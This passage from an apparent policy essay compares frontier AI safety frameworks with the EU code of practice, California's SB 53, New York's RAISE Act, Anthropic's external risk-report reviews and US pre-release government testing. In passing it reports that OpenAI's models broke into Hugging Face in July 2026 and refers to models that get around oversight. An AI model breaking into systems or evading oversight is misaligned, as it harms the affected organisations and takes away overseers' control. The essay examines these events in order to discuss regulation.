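At least three of the frameworks have changed since. Google DeepMind added its Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026, and OpenAI published a second framework in May. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The old policy earned 100% for testing frequency because of its rule on when to run full tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer contains that rule. It would probably also score lower on halting development, because its firm promises to delay now depend on what competitors do.

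Anthropic has clearly improved on another criterion, promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. All twelve companies scored 0% on this in 2025. Anthropic now promises that external reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of the company.

### What the EU code asks for

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law increasingly requires them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. According to the code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories will often need measures that are "at least the state of the art" and may use less advanced ones only if those can conclusively rule out the risk.

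Of the three sets of rules discussed here, the code comes closest to requiring the whole chain. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This keeps the signatory from running out of tiers as its models improve. The signatory must also set criteria for an acceptable level of risk, justify them, and leave a safety margin in case its estimates are wrong or its safeguards fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

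The company still chooses the criteria. It could set a tolerance of 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200 per year, or describe an unacceptable outcome without giving a probability. The code adds a regulator that can ask for the justification.

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The postponement of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 does not affect these powers.

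It is less certain that the office can use its powers well. Its model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post. He called on the office to use its powers more actively.

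### What California and New York ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to several subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The California State Assembly's analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed.

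Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, called this a mistake.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its wording, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), closely follows California's but asks the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. The framework must explain how the developer:

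- defines and assesses its capability thresholds
- applies safeguards based on the results
- reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would help with a problem SaferAI found in 2025, that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

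New York has set up a permanent office to oversee the RAISE Act. Developers must register with the office by the day the act takes effect, and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models and help the office review frameworks, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

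| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but a way to comply with rules the EU now enforces | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Capability thresholds | Must be measurable, with at least one still ahead of the model | Developer describes its own | Developer describes its own in detail |
| Acceptable level of risk | Developer sets and justifies it | Developer decides | Developer decides |
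| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Why the laws leave the tolerance open

None of the three sets a risk tolerance. A company could promise in its framework to release a model only after its leaders judge the risk acceptable, and a regulator in California or New York would struggle to show that the company had broken that promise.

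These laws may even discourage precision. Suppose one developer promises to detect 95% of planted misuse within a day and another promises "appropriate monitoring". If both detect 90%, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A company's lawyers would probably advise it to choose the second wording. Regulators could correct this by treating a vague framework as a violation in itself, and New York's requirement for detail gives them some basis to do that.

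The fines are also small for these companies. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. In New York, seven violations would cost it at most $19 million, less than the $20 million that safeguards cost in the earlier example of an uncertain test result. Bad publicity may well deter a company more than the fines.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the US think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives government the means to check their claims. The report says that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and has yet to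 decide how much detail frameworks should contain.

Regulators that wanted to demand more would also have few standards to draw on. New York's act requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and cover single-purpose systems.

The evidence so far does not include the most important number, which is how high the risk of catastrophic harm is. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not give this number for their systems, 張 reports. If the companies have not estimated the risk, a law that requires them to publish their reasoning will not provide an estimate. The representatives also would not commit to automatically blocking a model that failed independent safety tests.

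The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026, would have the oversight office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would then have to decide what level is unreasonable, a decision that all three existing texts leave to the developer.

### Who reviews Anthropic's risk reports

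Until regulators do more, much of the outside checking depends on companies inviting it. Anthropic has some of the most detailed rules for this. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and comment publicly on whether the reasoning is sound, where they disagree, and whether the company was right to withhold what it did. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review must have no close personal ties to its staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer.

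Anthropic has to commission such a review only when a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the published version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk. Mythos Preview's hacking ability alone, however dangerous, would not have triggered this requirement. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review of any report. That power is useful because it doesn't depend on the company's own assessment of its model.

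Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report before it goes to the board. The outside reviewer may receive it as late as a week after the board does, and then has 30 days to respond. Anthropic says it wants to move towards completing reviews before the board considers the report. Reports appear every three to six months and may describe the situation as it was 30 days before publication, so a model released just after one report's cut-off date could be in use for about seven months before the next report covers it. Anthropic would publish its own analysis of a significantly more capable model in the meantime, but its rules do not require an outside review of that analysis.

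Anthropic also commissions a yearly check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check deliberately excludes the quality of the results, so it could confirm that the company wrote every required report even if each one underestimated the risk tenfold.

Finding independent reviewers may be difficult. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment because no established organisations do this work. Few people have the expertise, and AI companies hire many of them. *Trust but Verify* had an author who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has joined OpenAI.

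### Testing by the US government

A government can intervene without a developer's invitation. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

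The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a developer that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's models has good reason to treat a request as mandatory.

This is a much stronger check than any published framework provides, but outsiders can't tell what standard the government applies. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Some secrecy is justified, since publishing test questions about weapons could help attackers and could let developers train their models to pass. But neither reason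 justifies withholding the level of risk the government will accept. Without knowing that level, developers cannot work out in advance how strong their safeguards must be, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

Thirty days is enough time to repeat a company's tests and look for jailbreaks, but not to build a missing safeguard, which can take months. Testing just before release also cannot prevent harm during development, such as the Hugging Face breach.

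### Amodei's proposal and the objection to it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

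The proposal would address several weaknesses of the present arrangements. Evaluators inside a company could watch how it uses a model before release, and officials could block a training run while the developer can still avoid creating the danger. The waiting period would give evaluators time to examine a model before it influenced its successor. But officials who can block a training run have to decide how much risk is too much, and they will decide case by case if the law does not set a tolerance.

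David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes a regulator that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is fair because Anthropic can afford a large compliance team more easily than a new competitor can, and it would probably have considerable influence over technical rules that few officials understand.

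The objection does not show that the risks are small or that companies should judge their own safeguards. Its strength also depends partly on how the rules are designed. New York's act puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares most newcomers the main costs, and lawmakers could do the same here. Capture is least likely if every large developer has to pass the same published tests, and most likely if officials decide privately which training runs may continue. The same objection applies to the government's current testing, which uses an unpublished standard.
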